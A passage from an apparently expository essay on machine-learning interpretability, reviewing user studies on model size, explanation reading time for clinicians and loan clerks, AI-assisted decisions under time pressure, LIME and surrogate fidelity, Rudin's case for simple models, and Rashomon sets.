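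A person using the plain set can explain one decision by pointing to the single rule that matched, while a person using the shorter model has to understand every intermediate result. But the single rule only lists the values of all ten features and doesn't show that the model is counting them. Someone who wants the reason for the decision will probably learn more from the shorter model, provided they understand what "even so far" means.

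No single measure of size is likely to capture all of this. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* mentions experiments in which Lage and colleagues used people's performance to choose among several proxies for interpretability. The proxy they chose differed from one data set to another.

### Evidence that smaller is not always easier

Some researchers have claimed that people may understand larger models better. The usual source is a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, but its evidence is confusing. They showed 50 students pairs of models and asked which model in each pair was more understandable. The models came from three algorithms that produce trees and three that produce rules. Fürnkranz quotes their conclusion that, at least in some cases, understandability is negatively correlated with size, and that this implies "the more complex or large a model is,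 the more understandable it is".

The two halves of that conclusion contradict each other, because a negative correlation means that larger models were *less* understandable. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study for the negative correlation, and Fürnkranz cites it as evidence against the assumption that shorter is better, but it can't support both. In any case, the students only gave their opinions, so the study didn't directly measure how quickly or accurately people can use a larger model.

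*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports experiments in which 390 people saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, and judged which was more plausible. They made nearly 3,000 judgments, on rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases, so the longer one was not simply more specific. Length made no difference in two of the four topics, and people had a weak preference for longer rules in the other two.

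Fürnkranz's slides include two rules from the mushroom data. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and correctly covers 2,160 mushrooms. The second classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and correctly covers 2,192. At five seconds a step, the first rule takes ten seconds to check and the second takes 50. Some people may still find a long rule like the second more convincing, because it gives a fuller picture of the mushroom.

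But people can be convinced by a rule without understanding it. Participants were told they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct, and nobody had to apply a rule to a new case. The results are a good reason not to assume that people prefer short explanations, but they don't show that people can work through long ones as quickly.

Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are more of a problem for small models, because they tested what people could do. They varied the number of inputs to a model and whether participants could see its calculations. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* summarises an early version as finding that people were best at simulating models whose calculations they could see, but were no better at correcting mistakes. In the version published in 2021, people simulated a small transparent model better but were worse at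 catching its serious mistakes. Perhaps following the arithmetic distracted them from asking whether the answer made sense.

A clerk could have the same trouble with a points score. If the score has no points for affordability, she could add the points correctly, get a total above the threshold, and approve a loan whose repayments are larger than the applicant's income. If she had seen only the verdict, she might have looked at the application and noticed the problem.

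### What answer time measures

Piltaver and colleagues found that people rated the questions that took longer to answer as more difficult. They regard this as confirmation that time is a suitable measure. That seems fair for comparing similar questions within one experiment, but answer time also depends on several things that have little to do with understanding.

Response times also depend on how people enter their answers. In the animal experiment, the task about changing an animal's class required as many clicks as the depth of the question, while the other tasks required one. Deeper questions in that task would therefore have taken longer even if people had seen the answer immediately. In the experiment with neural networks, participants must have spent much of their time on arithmetic. A good calculator would have made them faster without necessarily improving their understanding.

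The assumed five seconds a step is too short for the slowest people working on the networks and probably too long for the animal trees, where people had to look up and compare between one and seven features and averaged 17.8 seconds, including the time to read a table of ten features. Checking whether a frog has a backbone is much quicker than multiplying −218 by a decimal. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing models that require the same kind of work, but converting them into hours and days gives only a rough estimate.

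Recorded times also depend on participants' motivation and on which participants are excluded. Piltaver and colleagues showed participants how they compared with the best, average and worst performers after each task. Participants said afterwards that this had turned the survey into a competition, which encouraged them to be quick. Slack and his colleagues thought some of their participants kept working on the networks because they were afraid of losing their pay. The experiments on plausibility excluded anybody who spent less than three minutes on a page. If a bank paid its clerks by the number of applications they handled, they would probably simulate its model faster than participants paid a fixed sum, and perhaps less carefully.

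Short times are especially hard to interpret. A person may answer in ten seconds because the model is clear, because they guessed, or because they made a mistake early and did not notice. The students who looked for the unusual feature took a median of about 23 seconds and were wrong 36 per cent of the time. They might have done better with five minutes each, or they might have stopped because they believed they had found the answer. An experiment could test this by making people wait before answering, or by telling them their first answer was wrong and letting them try again.

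People also get faster with practice. Piltaver and colleagues noticed this in an early version of their survey, so they gave participants a practice question before each task and varied the order of the questions. Varying the order spreads the effect of practice evenly over the questions, but the averages still describe people who had been using such trees for less than an hour.

### Days or weeks with one model

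None of these experiments tested whether people can understand a model in days or weeks that they cannot understand in minutes. Participants in the animal survey took about 55 minutes on average, nearly half of it spent rating the questions and trees. The longest times that Slack and his colleagues mention are a little over half an hour. The claim about unlimited time concerns much longer periods and models thousands or millions of times larger than a network with 22 parameters.

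Researchers could test whether extra time helps by paying a group of people to study one medium-sized model for several weeks, though this would be expensive. The model could be a tree with 500 outcomes or a network with a few thousand parameters. Each week, participants would answer new questions without looking at the model. They would predict how a change in the input would change the output, briefly explain what the model does, and describe cases in which it behaves strangely. A second group could study a table of random verdicts of the same size. If the first group kept improving and the second improved only by memorising entries, the extra time would have given the first group more than a good memory of the model. If neither group improved much after the first day, they would probably need something other than more time.

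The nearest evidence comes from the animal survey, which compared experts with students. The experts had years of experience with decision trees, though not with these ones. They classified animals only about two seconds faster than the students, and the two groups did equally well at checking statements. The experts' advantage was much larger when they had to find the unusual feature. Long experience may therefore help people more with finding things in a model than with simulating it. But the experts differed from the students in other ways, including education, and some of the best students did as well as some of the best experts.

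## How much time do users have, and do explanations repay it?

People who use a model at work rarely have as much time for it as they would like. A doctor answering an alert may have less than a minute, a loan clerk ten or fifteen minutes, and an auditor several weeks. An explanation that suits the auditor may be useless to the doctor, and even one she can read in under a minute takes time she could have spent on the patient.

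### Seconds for an alert

Medical software records how long doctors keep an alert on the screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs to Identify Physician Actions Following Noninterruptive Alert Opening* (2019) tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors opened. These were ordinary alerts, not machine-learning predictions. In the five minutes after opening an alert, doctors spent an average of 106 seconds (median 64) on it and the patient's record. When they didn't go straight to the record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, long enough for three five-second steps.

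Postponing an alert also takes time. At the cancer clinics studied in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023), staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing an alert about smoking, and 52 seconds postponing it.

Explanations of a model's predictions can easily take this much time. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two experienced clinicians thought aloud while looking at explanations of a model that predicts whether a patient needs to be hospitalized. They averaged 17 seconds on SHAP, a popular method that shows which features contributed most to a prediction. They took between 20 and 30 seconds on a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on each other, and over 30 on a third method, AraucanaXAI. The study had only two participants, and talking probably slowed them down. Still, even SHAP took longer on average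 than the 15 seconds that doctors typically gave an alert they didn't follow up.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked ten doctors in intensive care and emergency medicine what they would want from such explanations. The intensive-care doctors imagined getting an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The model in this scenario updated its estimate every few minutes, so a doctor who spent longer than that on an explanation might be reading about an outdated prediction.

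The doctors wanted to know which features had produced the prediction and how certain the model was. They thought seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but not when time was short. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that explanations should be "parsimonious and timely". In their view, showing similar patients or explaining what would have changed the prediction only overloads an intensive-care doctor who has to act at once.

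These doctors were talking about tools they had not used. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used a system that warned them when a patient might have sepsis, a body-wide inflammatory response that damages the organs and often kills. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it just compared measurements with fixed thresholds. They did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. The system could show which features mattered, but other demands on their time limited how much they explored this.

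They had learned in other ways when to trust the system, such as by watching what it did with different patients, attending training sessions and listening to colleagues. Most of this happened when they were not making a decision. They could also check an alert by going to look at the patient. The developers had made this easier by delaying each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so the clinicians got less warning in exchange for alerts they could check.

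Over two years, clinicians at five hospitals seem to have had more than a few seconds to respond to the system's alerts. They entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of the 31,591 alerts, 53 per cent within an hour and 73 per cent within three hours. These figures measure delay rather than reading time, and the clinicians may have been shorter of attention than of time. Reading a 30-second explanation for every alert would have taken 263 hours in total, or a little over four minutes a day at each hospital. That seems manageable, though the reading would probably have come when staff were busiest.

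Other clinicians value explanations more. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) describes interviews by Hassan and colleagues with clinical professionals, who considered explanations essential for trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. This may fit with what the sepsis clinicians said, since a doctor who already agrees with an alert has little reason to find out how the model reached it.

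There is little evidence that explanations change what clinicians do. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a systematic review, counted 64 studies that reported explanations. Few of them showed how the explanations would alter clinicians' behaviour or improve outcomes, and most of the explanations described the model in general rather than its prediction for one patient. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, found a similar gap in research on explanation methods, where only three of the publications they compared had evaluated a method with a survey or interviews.

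### Minutes for a loan, weeks for an audit

A clerk with twelve minutes for each loan application would spend about 4 per cent of that time reading a 30-second explanation, which seems reasonable if it helps her make better decisions. She could work through a linear score on ten features in under three minutes, but that would leave her much less time to read the application.

An auditor with three 40-hour weeks has time for 86,400 steps, which is enough to read every test in a full decision tree with sixteen levels but not seventeen.

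### Decisions against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how people use an AI's advice when they are short of time. Online participants acted as doctors for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, one rule prescribed tranquilizers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. If low blood pressure was not on the list of symptoms, the participant had to infer it from another rule.

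A simulated AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice by naming the symptom that the participant would otherwise have had to infer. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, and one that worked but was second best, which earned half a point, the other 20 per cent of the time. Its average score was therefore 70 per cent.

In the second, larger experiment, 316 people treated aliens for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could continue past zero. One group got no advice from the AI, another saw its advice immediately, and a third saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three. The last column of the table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or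 second best.

| Advice | Timer | Score | Seconds per alien | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Immediate | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Immediate | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | No | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| Mixture | Yes | 73% | 54 | 44% |

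With a timer, people who saw the advice immediately were faster than those who had to answer first, and their scores were not significantly different, but they followed poor advice more often. At each group's average speed, somebody with immediate advice would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, gaining 22 points and losing 8, while somebody who had to answer first would treat about 22, gaining 17 points and losing 5. An emergency department with a long queue might prefer immediate advice, but having people answer first is better if mistakes are much worse than delays.

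The experiment does not show whether the explanation was worth reading, because nobody received a recommendation without one. The people who saved time may have read the explanation and checked it quickly, or ignored it and copied the answer. The large increase in how often they followed poor advice suggests at least some ignored the explanation and copied the answer.

Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it less often scored better than both the AI alone and people without advice. The other half scored better than people without advice but not significantly better than the AI. This difference between the halves is partly true by definition, since following poor advice lowers a person's score. However, when the researchers split people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes, they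 found much the same difference in the second ten.

The two halves seemed to need different kinds of help. On hard, timed puzzles, the half who tended to follow poor advice scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice immediately and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half did about as well either way, and were faster with immediate advice. Personality questionnaires barely predicted which half a person would belong to, so an employer would probably have to watch people work to find out.

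In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with a timer in some blocks and not in others. Once people had worked with the timer, they stayed fast when it was removed. If doctors behave the same way, those who learn to use a tool on a busy ward may keep using it hastily on a quiet one. But the participants were not doctors, and everything they needed was on the screen.

### What checking costs

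Accepting an AI's answer unchecked can be reasonable if checking takes a lot of effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of a correct answer. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. An explanation should therefore reduce mistakes mainly when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

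They tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. It made no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25 either, though the researchers had expected one. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. The advantage disappeared when the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up").

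In one version, the route turned blue after it went through a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. A real system that could mark its own mistakes this clearly would probably correct them first.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The basic pay in these studies was four dollars for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, a check is worth 0.2 cents on average at the lower reward and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants who valued their time at the basic rate would therefore spend at most 0.6 seconds on a check at the lower reward and 30 seconds at the higher one. They presumably did not do this calculation, but the higher reward clearly gave them much more reason to be careful.

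The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between higher pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with an explanation as well, and the offers changed until participants had little preference between the two. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one, which is a little under two cents, or about six seconds of basic pay.

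A bank can use the same reasoning to work out how much time it spends to avoid each mistake. Suppose its model is wrong about 5 per cent of applications, and a 30-second explanation lets a clerk catch one in five of these mistakes. In a hundred applications, the clerk will spend 50 minutes reading explanations and catch one mistake. That time is well spent if a bad loan costs the bank thousands, provided that the explanations don't also lead her to overrule the model when it is right.

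### Being able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations help people with a decision only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld are particularly interested in when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

In a maze, for example, finding the way out is slow but following a marked route is quick. This resembles the NP problems described earlier, where a "yes" may be hard to find but is easy to confirm. It also has the same limitation, since a marked route that goes through a wall does not prove that no other route exists.

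The possible saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a person needs *t* seconds to do a task alone and *c* seconds to check the AI's answer, and the AI is right with probability *p*. If the person checks first and does the task only when the answer turns out to be wrong, the average time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

The average time is less than *t* whenever *c* is less than *pt*. For a task that takes 60 seconds and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, any check shorter than 48 seconds saves time on average. A five-second check reduces the average to 17 seconds.

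Even a very inaccurate AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80 per cent of images correctly on her own and gets help from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, her accuracy rises to 82 per cent. With the times above, though, she would save only one second per image on average.

The calculation assumes that checking an explanation settles whether the answer is right, but checking a typical explanation of a loan decision doesn't settle that. Suppose the explanation is that the bank's model refused an applicant mainly because of a missed payment. The clerk can find the missed payment in the file within seconds, but she still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Even if two borrowers have identical applications, one may repay while the other defaults.

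Fok and Weld point out two further ways a list of important features can mislead. The explanation can be believable when the answer is wrong, so the reader accepts the answer. It can also be bad when the answer is right, and the reader may then reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

They compare 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one about lending, they did not. In the last three, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but this was also true when the AI gave only a recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports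 a similar result from a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues. In 52 health care studies, clinicians working with AI systems outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

The pattern in the 29 results is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations made an answer checkable, and that is easier to decide when the results are already known. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, which differ from loans and medicine in ways besides checkability. Still, the theory fits the interviews about sepsis rather well, since those clinicians could check an alert by examining the patient and did not much miss an explanation of the model's calculations.

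### Time spent once and time spent every day

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases. They accept that explanations may be more useful for improving a model, auditing it or learning from it. In these uses, the time one person spends on an explanation can benefit many later decisions.

Suppose the explanation for a model's lung cancer diagnosis highlights a flaw in the scan outside the lung. A doctor who notices this can disregard that prediction, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself. If a developer notices it during testing, she can correct the model before any doctor uses it. Even if finding the problem takes her a week, the correction benefits every patient whose scan the model later analyses.

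People can also learn where a model tends to fail. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow, so they override it there without studying how the camera made each choice. Similarly, a clerk who knows that the loan tree ignores affordability for people with a missed payment could accept most of its decisions quickly and look carefully at that group.

Suppose a bank clerk spends eight hours studying a model and then uses it for 10,000 decisions. That is 2.9 seconds of study per decision. If she instead reads a 30-second explanation each time, she spends 83 hours reading. Studying the model takes less time overall once she has made more than 960 decisions, which is 24 working days at forty decisions a day. If the bank replaces its model with a very different one every month, she will hardly ever reach that point.

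The comparison also depends on how many people need to understand the model. If twenty clerks share the 10,000 decisions and each studies the model for eight hours, they spend 160 hours in total, nearly twice as long as reading all the explanations would take. With ten clerks or fewer, studying the model takes less time than reading the explanations. A bank could also have one person study the model and then spend half an hour teaching the others its main weaknesses, much as the sepsis clinicians learned from training and from colleagues.

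The clerks could save most of the 83 hours by reading an explanation only when they disagree with the model. If they disagree in 5 per cent of cases, they would spend a little over four hours reading explanations across all 10,000 decisions. However, they might miss cases where they and the model make the same mistake.

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal cannot spread her time over thousands of decisions, but she may gladly spend an evening on the one that affects her. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law, which concerns automated decisions with significant effects on a person. An explanation can be worth her time even if it does not prove that the bank was wrong. If she learns from it that the bank counted a payment as missed when she had made it, she can correct the record and apply again.

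## Does a time limit favour simple models over explanations of complex ones?

If a bank's clerks have one minute to understand each decision, the bank can either use a model small enough to work through in a minute or keep a larger model and give the clerks a one-minute explanation of it. Both meet the time limit, so the limit alone doesn't favour either. The small model may be less accurate, while the short explanation will usually leave something out or get something wrong.

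### Shrinking the model

The points score from earlier, which adds or subtracts points for five yes-or-no items and approves anyone with at least 4, can be worked through within the one-minute limit. A clerk looks up five items, does four additions and compares the total with 4. These ten steps take 50 seconds. A score with *k* yes-or-no items takes 2*k* steps, so the limit allows at most six items.

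A learning algorithm can take this limit into account from the start. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a typical set-up, in which the algorithm looks for the model that minimises

average loss + *C* × interpretability penalty

and also obeys any fixed constraints on its form. The loss measures how badly the model fits past cases. For a points score, it could be the share of past cases that the score gets wrong, and the penalty could be the number of items. If *C* is 0.01, an extra item is worth adding only if it prevents more than 10 errors per 1,000 past cases. A bank that cares only about the one-minute limit could set *C* to zero and simply forbid scores with more than six items.

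Finding the best score takes a lot of computing. There are about 1.55 billion ways to choose five features out of 20 and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5. A quicker method is to train an ordinary linear model and round its weights, but this can throw away useful information. Suppose the linear model gives 5 points for a steady job and 0.4 points for each of three smaller advantages. Rounding removes all three, although together they are worth 1.2 points.

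Also, no choice of points can reproduce the loan tree. The tree approves someone whose only "yes" is affordable repayments, and someone with a missed payment and a guarantor. It refuses someone whose only "yes" is a guarantor, and someone with a missed payment and affordable repayments. Together, the two approved applicants have the same features as the two refused ones, so the two pairs would have the same total points. But each approved applicant would need more points than each refused one, so the approved pair would need a higher total.

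### Shortening the explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a well-known method for explaining a single prediction, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs:

1. The program makes altered copies of the applicant's details by changing some of the features.
2. It runs the complex model on every copy and records the output.
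3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to these outputs, treating errors on copies with large weights as more serious.

The loan tree is small enough to show the whole calculation. Take the applicant with a clean record, a guarantor and repayments she can't afford. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible versions of her application. If the weight halves with each feature that differs from hers, the best linear fit is

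score = −0.11 + 0.67 × affordable + 0.33 × missed payment + 0.33 × guarantor

where each feature is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A score above 0.5 counts as approval.

| Missed payment | Affordable | Guarantor | Weight | Bank's decision | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Refuse | 0.22 |
| No | No | No | 1/2 | Refuse | −0.11 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | Approve | 0.89 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1/2 | Approve | 0.56 |
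| No | Yes | No | 1/4 | Approve | 0.56 |
| Yes | No | No | 1/4 | Refuse | 0.22 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/4 | Approve | 1.22 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1/8 | Refuse | 0.89 |

The first row is the applicant, and the fitted score correctly gives a refusal. It also shows that affordable repayments would help her most and that, oddly, a missed payment would help too. But it counts her guarantor in her favour, while the bank ignores the guarantor because she has a clean record herself. In the last row, the score gives an approval where the bank refuses. Some mistake was unavoidable, since no linear formula can reproduce the tree.

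LIME would save no time with a model as small as the loan tree, but with a million-parameter network, a clerk could read three numbers instead of spending 116 days on the calculation. The computer would have to run the network on a random sample of copies, often several thousand. The clerk could also ask for an explanation with only one feature. For this applicant, that feature would be affordability, so the clerk would not learn about the odd effect of a missed payment.

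The explanation also covers only one applicant. A clerk can learn the points score once and use it for every applicant, but LIME has to fit a new formula for each application. If the clerk used this applicant's formula for someone with a missed payment, affordable repayments and no guarantor, she would get the wrong answer.

### A thousand applications with a one-minute limit

Suppose the five-item score makes the right decision in 82 per cent of cases and a complex model does so in 86 per cent. The bank also has a *surrogate* for the complex model, a second five-item score fitted to imitate that model's decisions on all applicants. Its fidelity is 90 per cent. A clerk needs 50 seconds to work through the surrogate and five more to compare the result with the complex model's decision.

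| Per 1,000 applications | Five-item score | Complex model with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 180 | 140 |
| Decisions the clerk's explanation gets wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Clerk's time per application | 50 seconds | 55 seconds |

The complex model makes 40 fewer mistakes, but its explanation is wrong about 100 decisions. The five-item score needs no separate explanation, because the clerk works through the model itself.

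The surrogate's fidelity to the complex model does not settle how accurate the surrogate is. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the number of the 100 disagreements in which the surrogate is right. It then gets *d* cases right that the complex model got wrong, and gets 100 − *d* cases wrong that the complex model got right. Its number of right answers is

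860 − (100 − *d*) + *d* = 760 + 2*d*

The surrogate's accuracy ranges from 76 per cent if *d* is 0 to 96 per cent if *d* is 100. *d* can be as high as 100 because the complex model makes 140 mistakes. If the surrogate disagreed with the complex model's right and wrong decisions at the same rate, *d* would be 14 and the surrogate would be 78.8 per cent accurate.

If *d* is more than 50, the surrogate is more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain, and the bank should use the surrogate for its decisions. If *d* is only a little over 30, the surrogate is still more accurate than the five-item score and just as quick to work through, so the bank should at least use it instead of the score.

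Suppose that 82 per cent is the best any five-item score can do. Then *d* can be at most 30, and the surrogate's accuracy is between 76 and 82 per cent. At least 70 of the 100 wrong explanations are about decisions that the complex model got right. A clerk who overruled the complex model whenever the surrogate disagreed would lose all of the complex model's advantage over the best five-item score.

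Whether 40 fewer mistakes are worth 100 wrong explanations depends on how much harm each does. If a wrong explanation does more than two fifths as much harm as a wrong decision, the score is better. A false explanation might lead a refused applicant to spend a year saving money when she needed a guarantor instead. If a shop's model chooses which advertisement to show, hardly anyone will mind a false explanation.

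### The case for simple models

A surrogate can also match a model's output but give the wrong reasons for it, so the 100 wrong explanations in the loan example are a minimum. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of models that predict rearrest. Most use age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race, and a judge who read it would think the model used race too.

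Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. This is convincing for surrogates meant to cover every case, but less so for explanations that cover only part of the model's behaviour. For example, "anyone with a steady job and a guarantor gets a loan" is short and completely true of the points score, though it leaves out most of what the score does. A program can sometimes find exact statements like this for complex models too, although the search may be very slow for a large network.

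Her main practical example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict new arrests. She compares it with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm produced. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

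The rules contain five conditions, so a person can check them all in ten steps, or 50 seconds. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, and looking each one up once would take nearly eleven minutes. Rudin reports that typing errors in these factors seem to be common. A judge reading the three rules can see at once that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

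Experts designed COMPAS without using a standard learning algorithm, so matching its accuracy does not show that three rules can match the best complex model. However, Rudin cites other studies in which complex and simple models were about equally accurate at predicting new arrests. She also thinks, from its documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. If she is right, the main obstacle to understanding COMPAS is secrecy, which more reading time would not remove.

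Rudin also thinks that simple models can lead to better accuracy because they help people find problems in the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. In this case, the people who needed to understand the model were the analysts, who had far more than a minute to do so.

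Rudin and her colleagues later wrote that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They don't equate interpretability with smallness, though, and they accept that making a model smaller nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially when it is extremely small. A clerk who has to work through the whole model in one minute needs a very small one, so their general claim gives limited support to choosing a six-item score.

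### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

There is also a more theoretical reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists. On many problems, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all models *f* in some collection for which

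error of *f* on past cases ≤ lowest error of any model in the collection + *θ*

Here *θ* is the extra error that somebody is willing to accept. If the set is large, it may well contain a simple model. For example, suppose 1 per cent of the models in a complex collection are accurate enough, and somebody picks 500 models from it at random. The probability that none is accurate enough is about 0.99^500, or 0.7 per cent.

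Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, so they also prove a result that doesn't assume random sampling. If every model in the complex collection has a simple model close to it, and small changes in a model's predictions make only small changes in its measured error, then a large Rashomon set must contain simple models.

They tested the idea on 38 public data sets, using five common learning algorithms. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees with up to seven levels. Whenever the set was large, all five algorithms had similar accuracy, usually within about five percentage points of each other. Even a "large" set contained only about 10^−37 per cent of the trees. The algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the estimated set was small.

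A bank can use this result without measuring a Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues recommend first running several standard algorithms, which is easy. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the harder search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

However, the experiments used a *θ* of five percentage points. By that standard, a score that is 82 per cent accurate is almost as good as a model that is 86 per cent accurate, so the bank's 40 extra mistakes would not count as a difference. The simpler models were also not always quick to use. One was logistic regression, and most of the data sets had 15 to 25 features. With 20 features, its multiplications, additions and comparison take 41 steps, or almost three and a half minutes.

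### What a size limit does to accuracy

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains why requiring a simple model can lower accuracy, raise it or make no difference. The paper treats the requirement as restricting the algorithm to a subset of the models it could otherwise choose. The error of the chosen model then has two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best model in the subset. The *estimation error* is the extra error that arises because the algorithm, with limited data, may not pick that model.

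A restriction cannot reduce the approximation error, because the best model in the full collection is at least as good as the best model in any part of it. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller collection gives the algorithm fewer chances to fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose the best complex model has an error of 10 per cent and the best simple one 13 per cent. The table shows what might happen with a few hundred past loans and with a million.

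| | Complex models | Simple models |
|---|---|---|
| Few loans | 10% + 8% = 18% | 13% + 2% = 15% |
| Many loans | 10% + 1% = 11% | 13% + 0.5% = 13.5% |

If the bank has data on only a few loans, it should choose the simple model even if nobody will ever read it. A longer time limit can therefore make the chosen model less accurate. If clerks get ten minutes instead of one, the algorithm can choose from more models, but it may not have enough data to choose well.

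The requirement can also make learning much slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and". Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule in this short form, even when one fits the data perfectly. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent but much longer rule, if the bank accepts one. With 20 yes-or-no features, the algorithm chooses from as many as 64,000 small clauses, and the rule may be far too long to read in a minute.

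How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the data and the kind of model. On 18 data sets, Rüping trained four kinds of model, including a decision tree, a linear model and a nonlinear support vector machine (a complex model that compares each new case with stored past cases). The tree was more than two percentage points less accurate than the nonlinear model on nine data sets, and 11.5 points less accurate on one of them. The linear model was more than two points less accurate than the nonlinear model on only four. On a data set with 106 cases and 228 features, the linear model was about three points more accurate, a difference of only three or four cases.

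But some of these linear models are far too large to read in a minute. One of Rüping's data sets had 552 features, so a prediction that uses all of them takes 1,105 steps, or about 92 minutes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* made the general point that no type of model is interpretable at every size. A bank that chooses a linear model because it is supposed to be simple may find that its clerks don't have time to use it.

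More recent comparisons also give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists on 16 classification tasks from drug research, but the difference was limited. The same review describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that simple models were not inherently more explainable than complex ones. A bank that gives up accuracy for a simple model might therefore find that its clerks understand it no better than a complex one.

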